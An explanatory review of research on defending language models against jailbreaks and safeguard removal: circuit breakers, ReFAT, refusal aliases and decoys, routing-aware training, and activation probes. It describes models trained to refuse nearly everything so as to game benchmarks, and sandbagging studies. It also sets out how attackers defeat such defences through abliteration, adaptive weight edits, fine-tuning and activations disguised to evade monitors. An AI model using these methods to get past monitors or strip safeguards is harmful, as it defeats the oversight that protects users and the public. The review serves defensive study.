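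The ability had survived, since the circuit-broken model was nearly as accurate as before when given the password. When the team removed the adapters that rerouting had added, the ordinary lock returned. Le and colleagues attribute the resistance to rerouting acting again each time the model processes text, so that later layers undo a change made in earlier ones. In one experiment, a more elaborate fixed edit brought the activations very close to those of the unlocked model, with an error of only 1% along the direction that controlled the ordinary lock, but the model's answers did not improve. Activations that look right by such a measure can still fail to produce the behaviour that normally goes with them, so the effect on activations alone is not a reliable way to judge a defence or an attack.

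The result depends partly on how you measure success. Le and colleagues repeated the test on a circuit-broken model that another team had released. When the model only had to pick an answer, the edit appeared to recover 89% of its ability. When it wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% once they counted only coherent answers. Circuit breakers disrupt writing more than single choices, which is the right priority for most jailbreaks because a person who wants instructions needs several readable paragraphs.

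Two further studies qualify the finding. In the same month, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) found in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* that edits at a single layer failed in all 15 runs on larger circuit-broken models, but that a different internal intervention restored the full ability in all three models they used. In November, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reported in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* that, in contrast to the earlier finding, fine-tuning led to higher accuracy in circuit-broken models than in ordinary locked ones. Using released versions of Mistral, they reached 58% accuracy after fully fine-tuning a circuit-broken model and 28% with its ordinary locked counterpart. For a second pair of models, the figures were 29% and 18%. These results don't directly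 contradict the 19%, because they are plain accuracies rather than shares of a lost ability, and repeated runs on the same model varied widely. But they make it unsafe to assume that circuit breakers generally protect against fine-tuning.

The experiments with locked models measure resistance to a fixed change that someone works out once and applies to everything. Abliteration is such a change, so a circuit-broken model might hold up better against it than an ordinary chat model would. The low success rate of the refusal-direction attack in 2024 also suggests this. But the locked models answered multiple-choice questions or wrote code, and nobody in these experiments searched for a jailbreak. Le and colleagues note that attacks tailored to each request do break circuit breakers. Their finding is consistent with the 100% success rates from 2024 and 2025, because a defence can withstand one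 change made in advance and still fail when an attacker can adjust the input for every request.

Attackers also have a simpler way round circuit breakers when the original model is already public. They can download the original Llama 3, for example, instead of the version with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers can protect an open-weight model only if its developer adds them before release and never publishes the version without them.

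Even then, people can fine-tune what they download. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research that ranked circuit breakers best among the methods it compared for resisting such tampering. But they also report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods for resisting tampering. They instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by later training. The filter combined a keyword list with a text classifier, and building it required no knowledge of what happens inside a model.

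Circuit breakers were still useful alongside the filter. A filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge but can use it if someone supplies it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breakers helped prevent this. No combination of the defences worked when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned a model and supplied the missing information.

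## Which defences were built from the refusal direction, and do they hold?

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) is the clearest example of a defence that uses the refusal direction, which circuit breakers do not. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), a team at Meta, introduced it in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, a few months after Arditi and colleagues published their explanation. The Meta team first tried to show that very different jailbreaks all weaken the signal along this direction, then trained models to refuse without that signal.

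### Four attacks and one direction

The team ran four kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using 400 harmful requests. The first adds an adversarial suffix. The second, AutoDAN, evolves its prompts over many generations. The third, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request until the target answers it. The fourth uses a fixed set of templates written by people. For each attack, the team measured how far, and in which direction, the average activation moved on the requests where the attack succeeded.

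All four attacks moved the models' internal representations of harmful requests away from the refusal direction, much more than chance would predict. To test whether this shift helped the attacks succeed, Yu and colleagues reran the successful jailbreaks while resetting the refusal score to its average for harmful requests with no attack added. Most of the attacks then failed, and the models wrote as well as before.

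This is better evidence than a plot of clusters. If an attack hadn't changed the refusal score, resetting the score would have made little difference, so the drop was probably necessary for most of these attacks to succeed. The test doesn't show why the score dropped. The model may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and failed to act on it.

Yu and colleagues call this a universal mechanism, but four attacks are too few to show that. Chua and colleagues later found that when jailbreaks reworded a request, Llama 3.1 8B answered even though its refusal signal stayed high.

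### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Adversarial training lasted as a defence in image classification, but it takes a lot of compute for language models, because finding each new attack to train on can require thousands of runs of the model. If jailbreaks mostly lower the refusal score, a developer can skip the search and lower the score directly during training.

ReFAT does this by subtracting the refusal direction *r* from the model's activations on some of the harmful requests in the training data, and training the model to refuse them anyway. For a harmful request with activation *h*, the loss is

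*L* = −*p* log *P*(refusal | *h* − *r*) − (1 − *p*) log *P*(refusal | *h*)

where *p* is the share of harmful requests that get this treatment. A second term trains the model to keep answering harmless requests, whose activations the method leaves alone. Training gradually changes the direction, so the method recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Once training is over, the model runs normally.

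In the earlier example with two-number activations, *r* was (3, 4). Subtracting it moves the harmful requests from (6, 1) and (8, 1) to (3, −3) and (5, −3). The harmless requests are at (3, −2) and (5, −4), so the two groups now have the same average, and the model has to use some other difference to tell them apart. Two numbers leave few other differences to use, but a real activation has thousands of numbers.

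The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B after different kinds of training, and how many passes through the model each training step requires. R2D2 searches for adversarial suffixes during training. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) searches for harmful changes to the model's numerical inputs, and latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same for its activations.

| Training | PAIR | Suffix | Direction removed | Forward passes | Backward passes |
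|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 27.1% | 53.3% | – | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 29.1% | 28.3% | 50.8% | 1 | 1 |
| R2D2 | 19.4% | 22.5% | 43.9% | 2,566 | 6 |
| CAT | 16.1% | 11.8% | 36.5% | 11 | 11 |
| LAT | 20.7% | 9.1% | 45.0% | 11 | 11 |
| ReFAT | 11.5% | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.5 | 1 |

The row for ordinary refusal training is the most useful comparison, because that training used the same data as ReFAT and differed only in leaving the refusal direction in place. It achieved almost nothing, so ReFAT's improvement came from removing the direction. Nobody could have designed ReFAT without knowing about the direction, so this defence depended on the explanation of why attacks work.

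The fall from 53.3% to 10.4% is the least surprising result, since that attack does to the model roughly what the training did. The drop for PAIR is more informative because the training data contained no rewritten prompts. Against suffix attacks, CAT and LAT did slightly better than ReFAT without using any theory of refusal. The explanation therefore helped mainly by replacing a compute-heavy search with a subtraction. Yu and colleagues estimate that ReFAT needs about 1,700 times less compute than R2D2 and 10 times less than CAT and LAT. The first figure includes only forward passes, and adding backward passes brings it closer to 1,000.

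They also argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. In their test, directions from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random directions. This is weak evidence, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost every random direction has little to do with refusal.

Llama's score on MMLU fell only slightly, from 65.9 to 65.2, and it still answered 97.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. PAIR's success rate also fell on the other two models, from 69.7% to 21.8% on Mistral and from 38.4% to 8.8% on Gemma.

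Some of the suffixes that still worked made Llama answer in Italian or colloquial English. Yu and colleagues computed the direction from instructions in standard English, and they suggest that a more varied set would help. Explaining why the attacks work led to this suggested fix, but it also shows how much the defence depends on which instructions are averaged to compute the direction.

### An outside test of ReFAT

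The only adaptive test of ReFAT by another team seems to be in Muhamed, Diab and Smith's *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026). They propose a rival defence, so they had a reason to want ReFAT to do badly, but they also report results in which other methods beat their own. They tested a publicly released copy of Llama 3 8B with ReFAT against three attacks that require access to the weights: standard removal of the refusal direction, an adaptive version tuned to each defended model, and an automated search for the most effective edit to the weights.

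| Llama 3 8B | Standard removal | Adaptive removal, worst case | Automated weight edit | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% | – | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% | 98.4% |

RepBend is another method that reshapes a model's activations during training. All three defences performed very well against the standard attack but failed against the adaptive one. The automated edit succeeded nearly as often against ReFAT as against the undefended model, and 82.3% of the time against LAT. Training a model to cope with changes to its activations evidently does not protect it from someone who edits its weights.

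Even the 60% figure overstates how well ReFAT holds up, because the adaptive attack often damaged the model instead of getting it to comply. The model's conversation score, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 7.37 to 2.46 in the first round of the attack. A model that writes badly gives fewer usable harmful answers even when it doesn't refuse.

Muhamed and colleagues also ran ready-made jailbreaks, which matter more for a closed model. PAIR succeeded on 30.0% of requests with ReFAT and 55.1% without, a cut of a little under half, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported a cut of more than 60%. Suffixes succeeded on 30.6% with ReFAT and 27.7% without, so ReFAT gave no protection against them. The released copy also refused about 40% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the one in the original paper refused hardly any, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between the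 two copies. When Muhamed and colleagues trained their own versions, standard removal of the refusal direction succeeded on only 7.4% of requests for Gemma 2 but 57.6% for Mistral, though they tried only a few settings for each model.

Nobody appears to have published a prompt-based attack designed to defeat ReFAT. On the existing evidence, ReFAT seems to give a closed model some protection against rewritten requests, but it is unclear how well it protects against suffixes. It seems to give an open-weight model very little protection against a person with the right software.

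### Teaching a model to refuse at greater length

ReFAT was meant mainly to stop jailbreaks. Other defences take aim at abliteration.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of abliteration to the way models word their refusals. Llama 2, for example, begins nearly all of its refusals with the same few words. The researchers suspected that short, uniform refusals produce a concentrated signal in the activations, and that longer, more varied ones would spread it out.

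They had GPT-4o write extended refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help, and explains why. For example, the response to a question about faking email addresses briefly describes email spoofing before refusing. They mixed these with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers and fine-tuned three small models on the result. They then abliterated the models and asked them 550 harmful questions.

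| Refusal rate | Ordinary model | Ordinary, abliterated | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The attack was a fair version of standard abliteration. The team computed new directions from the defended models, tried those from every layer and token position, and kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The defensive training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then lowered the defended Llama's score by another 4.6 points and the smaller defended Qwen's by another 5.2, several times the drop it caused in the ordinary versions, so an attacker would also end up with a worse model.

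The refusal rates may be too high. Another language model graded the replies as safe or unsafe. An extended refusal opens with a harmless overview, so a reply that stopped after the overview would probably count as a refusal even if the model had never declined. The main comparison also doesn't show how much the length of the refusals matters, because it uses the original chat models rather than a model trained on the same requests with short refusals.

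As evidence about the mechanism, Abu Shairah and colleagues report the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Abliteration shrank it by 37.8% in the smaller ordinary Qwen model but only 13.4% in the version with extended refusals, and they attribute that version's continued refusals to this smaller drop. The Llama results don't fit this explanation very well. After abliteration, the distance was 83.3 in the ordinary model, which had mostly stopped refusing, and 61.0 in the defended model, which still refused almost everything. The refusal signal may be spread over more dimensions in the defended model, as the team believes, or its refusal may be determined later in the reply.

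The refusal direction inspired the defence of training on longer refusals, but the training itself doesn't use the direction. A developer could decide to try it after noticing how formulaic short refusals are. Abu Shairah and colleagues, for instance, cite earlier work that found safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply.

They tested only standard abliteration. No other team appears to have published an adaptive test. Muhamed and colleagues cite the defence but do not include it in their comparison.

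### Making the direction hard to find

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, leaves the wording of refusals alone and tries to hide the signal behind them. The method edits the weights so that components that would normally write the refusal direction into the activations write a small random vector, the alias, in its place. If a component's output is *u* and the alias is *a*, the new output is

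*u′* = *u* + (*u·r̂*)(*a* − *r̂*)

With the direction *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, a component that outputs (3, 4) has a refusal score of 5. Replacing *r̂* with the alias (0.02, −0.01) changes the output to (0.1, −0.05), a much fainter signal that points in a different direction. The method then corrects the later components so that they respond to the faint signal as they used to respond to the strong one. The model should still refuse, but an attacker who compares average activations will mostly find other differences between harmful and harmless requests.

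Truong abliterated two models with and without the defence, recomputing the refusal direction each time, and measured how strongly they still leaned towards refusing. Undefended Llama 3 8B fell from 10.0 to 5.7, while the version with aliases scored 7.8 after abliteration. Undefended Gemma 2 9B fell from 7.1 to −16.0. With aliases it ended at −1.3, which is much better but still well below the level before the attack.

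It is hard to say what these scores mean for someone using the model. The paper reports harmful answer rates of 1% to 2% with and without the defence, but abliterated models normally answer most harmful requests, so these rates presumably describe the models before the attack. A score based on refusal also misses defences that work in another way. Circuit breakers barely changed Llama's score after abliteration, but in tests by Muhamed and colleagues they cut the success rate of a similar attack from 85.1% to 1.1%, probably because they garble harmful answers rather than relying on the model to refuse.

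The defence did very little harm to Llama's performance. On Gemma, however, the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly dropped from 56.2% to 33.6%, a loss few developers would accept. In its abstract on the ICML 2026 website, Truong's *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases* describes the gain on Gemma as the largest of any defence tested. But the full paper reports a gain of 16.9 points for AlphaSteer, which steers activations while the model runs, although AlphaSteer reduced the model's mathematical ability even more.

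Truong acknowledges that the experiments cover only one attack and that a more sophisticated search might find the hidden signal. No one seems to have tested this defence independently.

The rival defence from Muhamed and colleagues also misleads the attacker, but by adding a signal. It edits a few neurons that contribute little to the model so that they add a large decoy, at right angles to the refusal direction, whenever a request looks harmful. An attacker who computes the difference in means then finds mostly the decoy, and erasing it leaves the real mechanism in place. The edit takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced the success rate of standard removal from 85.1% to 1.8% and that of the automated weight edit from 88.7% to 18.0%.

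Muhamed and colleagues, unlike Truong, tested their defence against an attacker who knew about it. This adaptive attack succeeded 65% of the time in the worst case. The version tested there used more varied decoys than the one that achieved 1.8%, and the team found that varying the decoys weakens protection against the standard attack, so a developer can't expect both results from the same model.

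Aliases and decoys could not exist without the refusal direction, since both work by changing what an attacker finds when looking for it. Like circuit breakers, they are useless if the original weights are already public. Neither was tested against fine-tuning, the older way to remove safeguards. None of the papers on aliases, decoys or ReFAT reports that a major developer has adopted the defence it describes.

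### Safety training that goes around the fault

An explanation can also show that an existing fix is more superficial than it looks. One such explanation concerns routing in mixture-of-experts models, not the refusal direction. These models contain many small subnetworks called experts. At each layer, a router chooses a few experts to process each token, so most of the model is idle at any moment.

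Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suspected that ordinary safety training can teach the router to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse, while leaving the experts that used to produce the harmful answers unchanged. The model would then look safe in a normal test, but a new attack might still reach the unchanged experts.

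To check, the team recorded which experts the original OLMoE model used on three types of jailbreak, then forced the fine-tuned model to use the same experts. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that got a harmless reply.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary safety training | Same, with original routing | RASA | Same, with original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
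| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Restoring the original routing erased between half and three-quarters of the gains from ordinary training. So the training had partly repaired the experts, but much of its apparent success came from avoiding them. Nobody could have seen this from the model's replies, which were almost perfect before the intervention.

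Liang and colleagues propose RASA as a remedy. It alternates between two steps. In the first, it finds the experts that are more active on successful jailbreaks than on plain versions of the same requests, and trains only those while the router stays fixed. In the second, it adjusts the router so that jailbreaks take the same path as the plain requests. Because RASA trains the experts under fixed routing, one would expect it to do well when the old routing comes back.

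Two further tests give stronger evidence that the method found experts that affect whether the model's replies are harmless. Restoring the original versions of the repaired experts in the RASA model reduced the share of harmless replies from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring randomly chosen experts reduced it only to 0.92. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 0.10 to 0.74.

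The team also designed an attack to bypass the repaired experts. It succeeded 12% of the time against RASA, 60% against ordinary safety training and 85% against the original model. This is a proper adaptive test, but it covers one attack on one small model and was run by the team that built the defence. No independent test seems to exist. An extended version of RASA still gave a harmful answer about half the time against an automated attack that adapts over several turns of conversation.

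RASA also depends on being trained on the right attacks. In a larger Qwen model, repairing experts against one type of jailbreak helped little against others, although Liang and colleagues say that such repairs carry over. After training on persuasion alone, the model gave harmless replies to every persuasion attack, but to none of the FlipAttack prompts and only 6% of the DeepInception ones. It resisted all three types only after training on all of them, and the share of harmless requests it refused then rose from 5% to 24%. Ordinary safety training made it refuse far more of these requests.

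Attackers have used the same kind of explanation. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which people with access to the model's weights got past refusal by interfering with a few experts or routers.

### Repairs designed by AI researchers

AI agents now design some safety training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to fix ten problems in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, checked the scores and tried again, for up to two days.

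Chen and colleagues use "well-characterized" in the title to describe failures that public benchmarks can measure, whether or not anyone understands what goes wrong inside the model. The agents had to improve the benchmark scores but did not have to find a cause.

Chen and colleagues still used an explanation of this kind. For jailbreaks, they combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the refusal direction, which they knew from the published literature. They later switched from training the model to imitate good answers to training it on pairs of better and worse answers, because that scored higher. They tested which parts of their methods mattered only in the case of flattery, so it isn't clear how much the refusal direction contributed to the jailbreak results.

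For all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On jailbreaks, it also beat the best of seven ideas from experienced human researchers. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while an agent team's best score came from about 150 attempts. The jailbreak fix also reduced the model's score for following detailed instructions by roughly 10 points.

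The fix generalised only because the agents had to improve on several kinds of attack at once. In a separate experiment, three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. On these benchmarks, a typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap to a perfect score. But on three benchmarks that each team had not seen, the winning method made almost no difference on average. Many of the highest scores came from models that had learned to refuse nearly everything, and a separate check on harmless requests was needed to exclude these models.

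The jailbreak benchmarks used fixed sets of attacks. Chen and colleagues also had another AI model invent new scenarios and question the repaired models for up to five turns. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than the untrained models in almost all of these audits. The audits are harder to prepare for than a fixed list of attacks, but the questioning model was not trying to exploit a weakness in a particular repair, and no outside team appears to have attacked the repaired models.

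## Can defenders monitor what attackers cannot see?

A monitor reads a model's activations while the model runs, and the system stops the reply if the activations look dangerous. Unlike ReFAT, aliases and decoys, a monitor doesn't change the model's weights. Monitoring suits a company that keeps its model closed, because outside attackers can't see the activations.

The attacker does learn whether the monitor blocked a reply. Someone who sends thousands of prompts can learn a lot from this, but much less than from the monitor's score, which would show whether each small change to a prompt had helped. A probe's weights are also close to the kind of small secret that Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep. A company can train a new probe without retraining the model, but a new probe trained on the same examples would probably react to much the same things.

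Defenders lose this advantage with an open-weight model, because attackers can also read its activations and can run it without a monitor. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, planned to release the weights of its Kimi K3 model by 27 July 2026, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation. When the weights came out, Callahan (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* that self-hosted copies have none of the operator's guardrails. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor its own service, but attackers can study a copy in private first.

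### Reading the reply together with the prompt

Anthropic's best-known monitors began as text filters. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were language models trained on artificial examples based on a written "constitution" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checked the user's prompt, and another checked only the reply. They increased the computing required by 23% and blocked 0.38% of real traffic.

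*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past these filters. Some prompts scattered pieces of a harmful request among harmless material, so the prompt filter didn't flag them. Others got the model to disguise its reply, so a filter that checked the reply without the prompt didn't flag it.

This explanation of why the attacks worked is behavioural, since it concerns only what text each filter could read. The fix follows almost directly from it. The team replaced the two filters with one "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt together with the reply as the model writes it. This required no special training, because the existing prompt filter did the job well.

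To test the change, Anthropic asked red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to look for a single jailbreak that would work on eight questions about these weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions and an automated grader, using a checklist, scored each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by about half, but at the old rate 226,000 queries would have produced only about four vulnerabilities, so the difference could be chance.

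The disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

### A probe on every token

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the filters it replaced. To bring the cost down, the team put a linear probe in front of it. At each token *t*, the probe computes

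*z*ₜ = *w·h*ₜ + *b*

and a sigmoid turns *z*ₜ into a probability of harm. Here *h*ₜ is a very long list that joins the token's activations from every layer. The model has already computed these numbers, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

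A probe that checks every token has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm in one conversation. The team therefore trained it on an average over 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 6 and the 15 before it score −2. The 6 alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average of all 16 scores is −1.5, which gives 18%. If all 16 tokens score 1, the probability is 73%, so steady moderate evidence counts for more than one spike. In use, the team replaced the 16-token average with a running average, which stores only one number between tokens.

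Training had another difficulty. Each label applied to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token, and an exchange that ends badly may begin innocently. Ordinary training would punish the probe for calling the innocent part harmless. The team instead weighted each position's error by

exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ)

where the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. If an exchange had just two positions, with averages of −3 and 2, their weights would be 0.007 and 0.993. The probe could call the first position harmless at almost no cost. In an exchange labelled harmless, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the probe's most alarmed moment, which trains it out of false alarms.

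On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions. But the probe and the text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, so combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

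In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to the Haiku classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. Because a flag from the probe only triggers a second check, the probe can flag many more exchanges than a filter that blocks replies directly could.

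| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 29 times less than the original filters. In a month-long shadow deployment, where it scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it, it would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own version of the old filters had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two text classifiers in sequence refused less than the system with the probe, so the probe's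 clear benefit is that it saves compute.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is better evidence than a static test because the red-teamers could change their approach in response to the system. But a bounty programme doesn't attract every kind of attacker. Experts working outside it found jailbreaks that worked on all the questions against the two text classifiers in sequence, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

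### Long prompts and diluted evidence

Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) in the same month. The researchers trained probes to recognise requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes did well on short prompts, but some failed almost completely when the harmful request was surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

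Much of the failure comes from averaging scores over the whole prompt, as the simplest probe does. If harmful tokens score 5 and ordinary ones score −1, a 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens averages 2. A 900,000-token prompt with the same 100 harmful tokens averages −0.999, almost the same as a prompt with none.

One remedy is to use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, so that harmless text can't dilute it. But a long prompt also contains many chances for a harmless token to score highly by accident. The design that the team selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, then keeps the highest:

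score = maxₜ (Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ)

where *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, *a*ⱼ is a learned weight for its importance, and the sums cover the ten tokens ending at *t*. The table gives error rates for several designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
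|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe: weighted average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Probe: highest token | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Probe: highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

A larger version of the highest-token probe flagged 82.1% of long ordinary prompts. The weighted average also worked when trained directly on long prompts, missing only 1.3% of attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

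Results are much worse in the last column than in the others. For those attacks, another Gemini model rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, with one attempt and no feedback, and the selected probe still missed 42.5% of them. Kramár and colleagues report an overall error of only 2.6% for this probe because they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable for a service with very few attackers among its users, but it means the overall figure mostly measures how often the probe raises false alarms.

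The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same prompts. Google's team also tried a sequence like Anthropic's, except that their probe classifies the clear cases itself and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model. This sequence had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Google now runs probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed that deployment. But they write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite the 2025 study of twelve defences as a reason to think that a significant reduction may be impossible. The probes they studied read only the prompt, so their results don't cover attacks that become recognisable only when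 the model starts to reply.

### Monitors in use by late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* listed activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of AI reviewers and human responders. SecurityWeek reported that the probes check every token a model produces and pass anything unusual to automated investigators, which look for signs such as data theft or unauthorised access. This is evidence that probes are practical at scale. But because the system monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour inside the company, it provides little evidence of how well probes work against people writing jailbreaks.

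The evidence from Anthropic is less specific. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card (the safety document released with a model) for two of the company's 2026 models, describes Fable 5.1 as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added. Classifiers can read text or activations, so this description doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 uses a probe.

The most detailed recent results come from the AI company Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that updates a small memory at every token, so its score can depend on earlier parts of a session. They divided long sessions into chunks, such as a single request or action, and had a language model label each one. Training on these labels taught the probe to locate harm within a session. With alarms set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a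 validation set of demanding cybersecurity work, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. The probe flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

Text monitors still had advantages over the probe. They flagged even fewer ordinary coding sessions, although they scored whole sessions while the probe checked every token. They were also better at telling harmful single requests from harmless ones when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

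Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had tuned against Reflection's model. The attacks had succeeded 8.27% of the time, but only 0.56% both succeeded and escaped the probe. Gray Swan had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 harmful behaviours it tried, and the probe reduced that number to 16. But the attacks had received no feedback from the probe, so this was a static test of the monitor.

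### Activations that look harmless

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers can make activations look harmless to many kinds of monitor while the model still produces harmful output. This undermines the hope that harmful output must leave a recognisable trace. How much this matters in practice depends on what the attacker can see and what they want the model to do.

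In the study's jailbreak tests, the attackers had full access to the model or could at least see its output probabilities and the monitor's score. An outsider attacking a closed model normally has neither kind of access. When Bailey and colleagues limited themselves to real text, they had to tailor each attack to a single request and found no text that evaded the monitor across many requests.

The better monitors caught most ordinary jailbreaks. Bailey and colleagues trained probes on harmful and harmless text that contained no jailbreaks, then tested them on several well-known types. When set to flag 1% of harmless cases, the better probes caught at least 90% of attempts using a typical type. Probes that read the reply did best, which fits Chua and colleagues' later finding that the signal of harm often returns once the model starts to answer. A monitor can therefore stop many people who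 copy a jailbreak from the internet, even if it would fail against someone who could see its score.

Evasion also made the model worse at a harder task. The researchers trained monitors to detect when the model was writing SQL, a language for querying databases, and then evaded them. The model still wrote SQL, but its code was wrong more often. If the same holds for other difficult work, evading monitors would hurt an attacker who wants a long piece of working code more than one who wants a few paragraphs of text. The study doesn't show how large the loss would be on other tasks.

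### Rebuilding JBShield

The monitor JBShield checks a model's activations for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a known type of jailbreak, and flags a prompt only when it finds both. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that an attack designed with knowledge of the monitor succeeded on up to 53.4% of requests, whereas JBShield's developers had reported that a similar attack never succeeded.

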